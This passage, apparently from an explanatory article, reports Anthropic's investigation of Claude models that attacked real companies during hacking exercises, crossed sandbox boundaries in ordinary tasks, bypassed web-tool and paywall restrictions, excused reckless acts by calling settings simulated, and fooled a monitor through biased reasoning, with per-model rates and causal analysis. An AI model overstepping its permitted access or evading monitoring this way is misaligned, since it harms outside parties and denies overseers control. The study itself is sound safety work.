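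The evidence also had little effect on what the model did. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model chose its plan, with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model said they might be real in 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it went ahead in about 45 percent with or without the stronger signs. It stopped using its original route only when it was told outright that it was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated route in 22 percent of replays.

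A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90 percent of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 percent of the time when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder. The model seems to have continued because of its own recent activity, which would make long runs riskier than short tests suggest.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, without checking for limits on its access. In replays, further proof that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut its activity against the company from about 69 to 23 percent, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading. An explicit ban from the operator stopped the activity completely.

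An unreleased research model eventually recognized that a company was real and stopped, but in replays from the same point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time.

Biased reasoning can also mislead software that monitors an agent. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when given the model's reasoning, and about 50 percent when given only the actions and their results.

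### The same conduct in simulated work

Anthropic then built simulations to see how common this conduct was. One was a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Others gave the agent ordinary software, data and operations work that it could finish only by crossing the boundary of its sandbox. The table shows the share of hacking runs in which the agent took a severely harmful action, and the share of ordinary work runs in which it tried to cross the boundary.

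| Model | Hacking exercise | Ordinary technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst model in every simulation, but its figures show that Sonnet 4.6 did worse in ordinary work. Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the boundary in ordinary work, yet it did serious harm in a third of the hacking runs. A model's conduct in one kind of situation is evidently a poor predictor of its conduct in another, much as agents' ranking by resolve rate can change with the harness or the task.

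The percentages are probably higher than they would be in normal use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior. In the hacking exercise, the models did severe harm only after they had described the situation as fake in some way, which it was. The simulation can't show what they would have done if they had believed it was real.

Milder cases occurred outside hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and got around both limits on its web tool and restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic considers these cases far less severe and says they had minimal impact. The company has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed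 Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

### Rewarded persistence or missing restraint

One possible explanation for these cases is that training rewarded finishing tasks by any means. Some of the training environments had flaws that would encourage this. When Anthropic froze changes to its production environments in April 2026, it flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat. In a simulated incident, a version of Opus 4.8 that had trained on environments open to cheating attacked an outside company in 38 percent of runs. None of the eight ordinary Claude models tested did so.

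Training may also have taught the models to assume that their surroundings are simulated. In about 1 in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest on a mock website or application and excused it by saying the setting was simulated. Some of these tasks had no working solution. The model was right about the setting, so it harmed nobody, but the same habit is misplaced on the real internet, where such actions can harm people.

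But the models were sometimes willing to give up. The early version of Opus 4.6 in the fourth incident accidentally made its task impossible, tried to abandon it, found that the command for giving up did not work, and tried seven more times. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a working way to quit, the model quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Mild biased reasoning also did not become more common during reinforcement learning, and in Mythos 5 it fell from 3.4 to 2.0 percent of episodes. If training were steadily rewarding such reasoning, one would expect it to increase.

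These results fit the second reading better, that the models had too little practice in stopping. Anthropic had built a few environments that make a task impossible for a legitimate reason and reward the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without, and released the one without, partly because employees found it much more usable. It now calls leaving them out a mistake. A later comparison from the same midpoint in training scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The average fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 with more of these environments, and to 4.1 in the released model.

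That comparison is the best available evidence about the cause, but the released model may have differed in another way. Its training also penalized unnecessary clarifying questions, and an agent that has learned not to ask is less likely to check whether a target is off limits. The score also comes from simulations. Finally, a remedy can work even if its absence did not cause the problem.

The incidents are not enough to determine which reading is correct. They are seven runs by four models with different training, and all seven were found because something had gone wrong. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, so whatever the cause was, it rarely led to this outcome. Every run involved broken exercises, misleading instructions and missing safeguards. Anthropic found no single root cause and has engaged METR, an independent organization that evaluates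 AI models, to investigate.

Both readings could also be true, since a habit of persisting does more harm in a model that has never practiced giving up. Anthropic has shown that adding flawed environments to training worsened one model's conduct and that adding practice at stopping improved another's. The models and tests differed, so we can't tell whether the flawed environments or the lack of practice at stopping contributed more to what happened.
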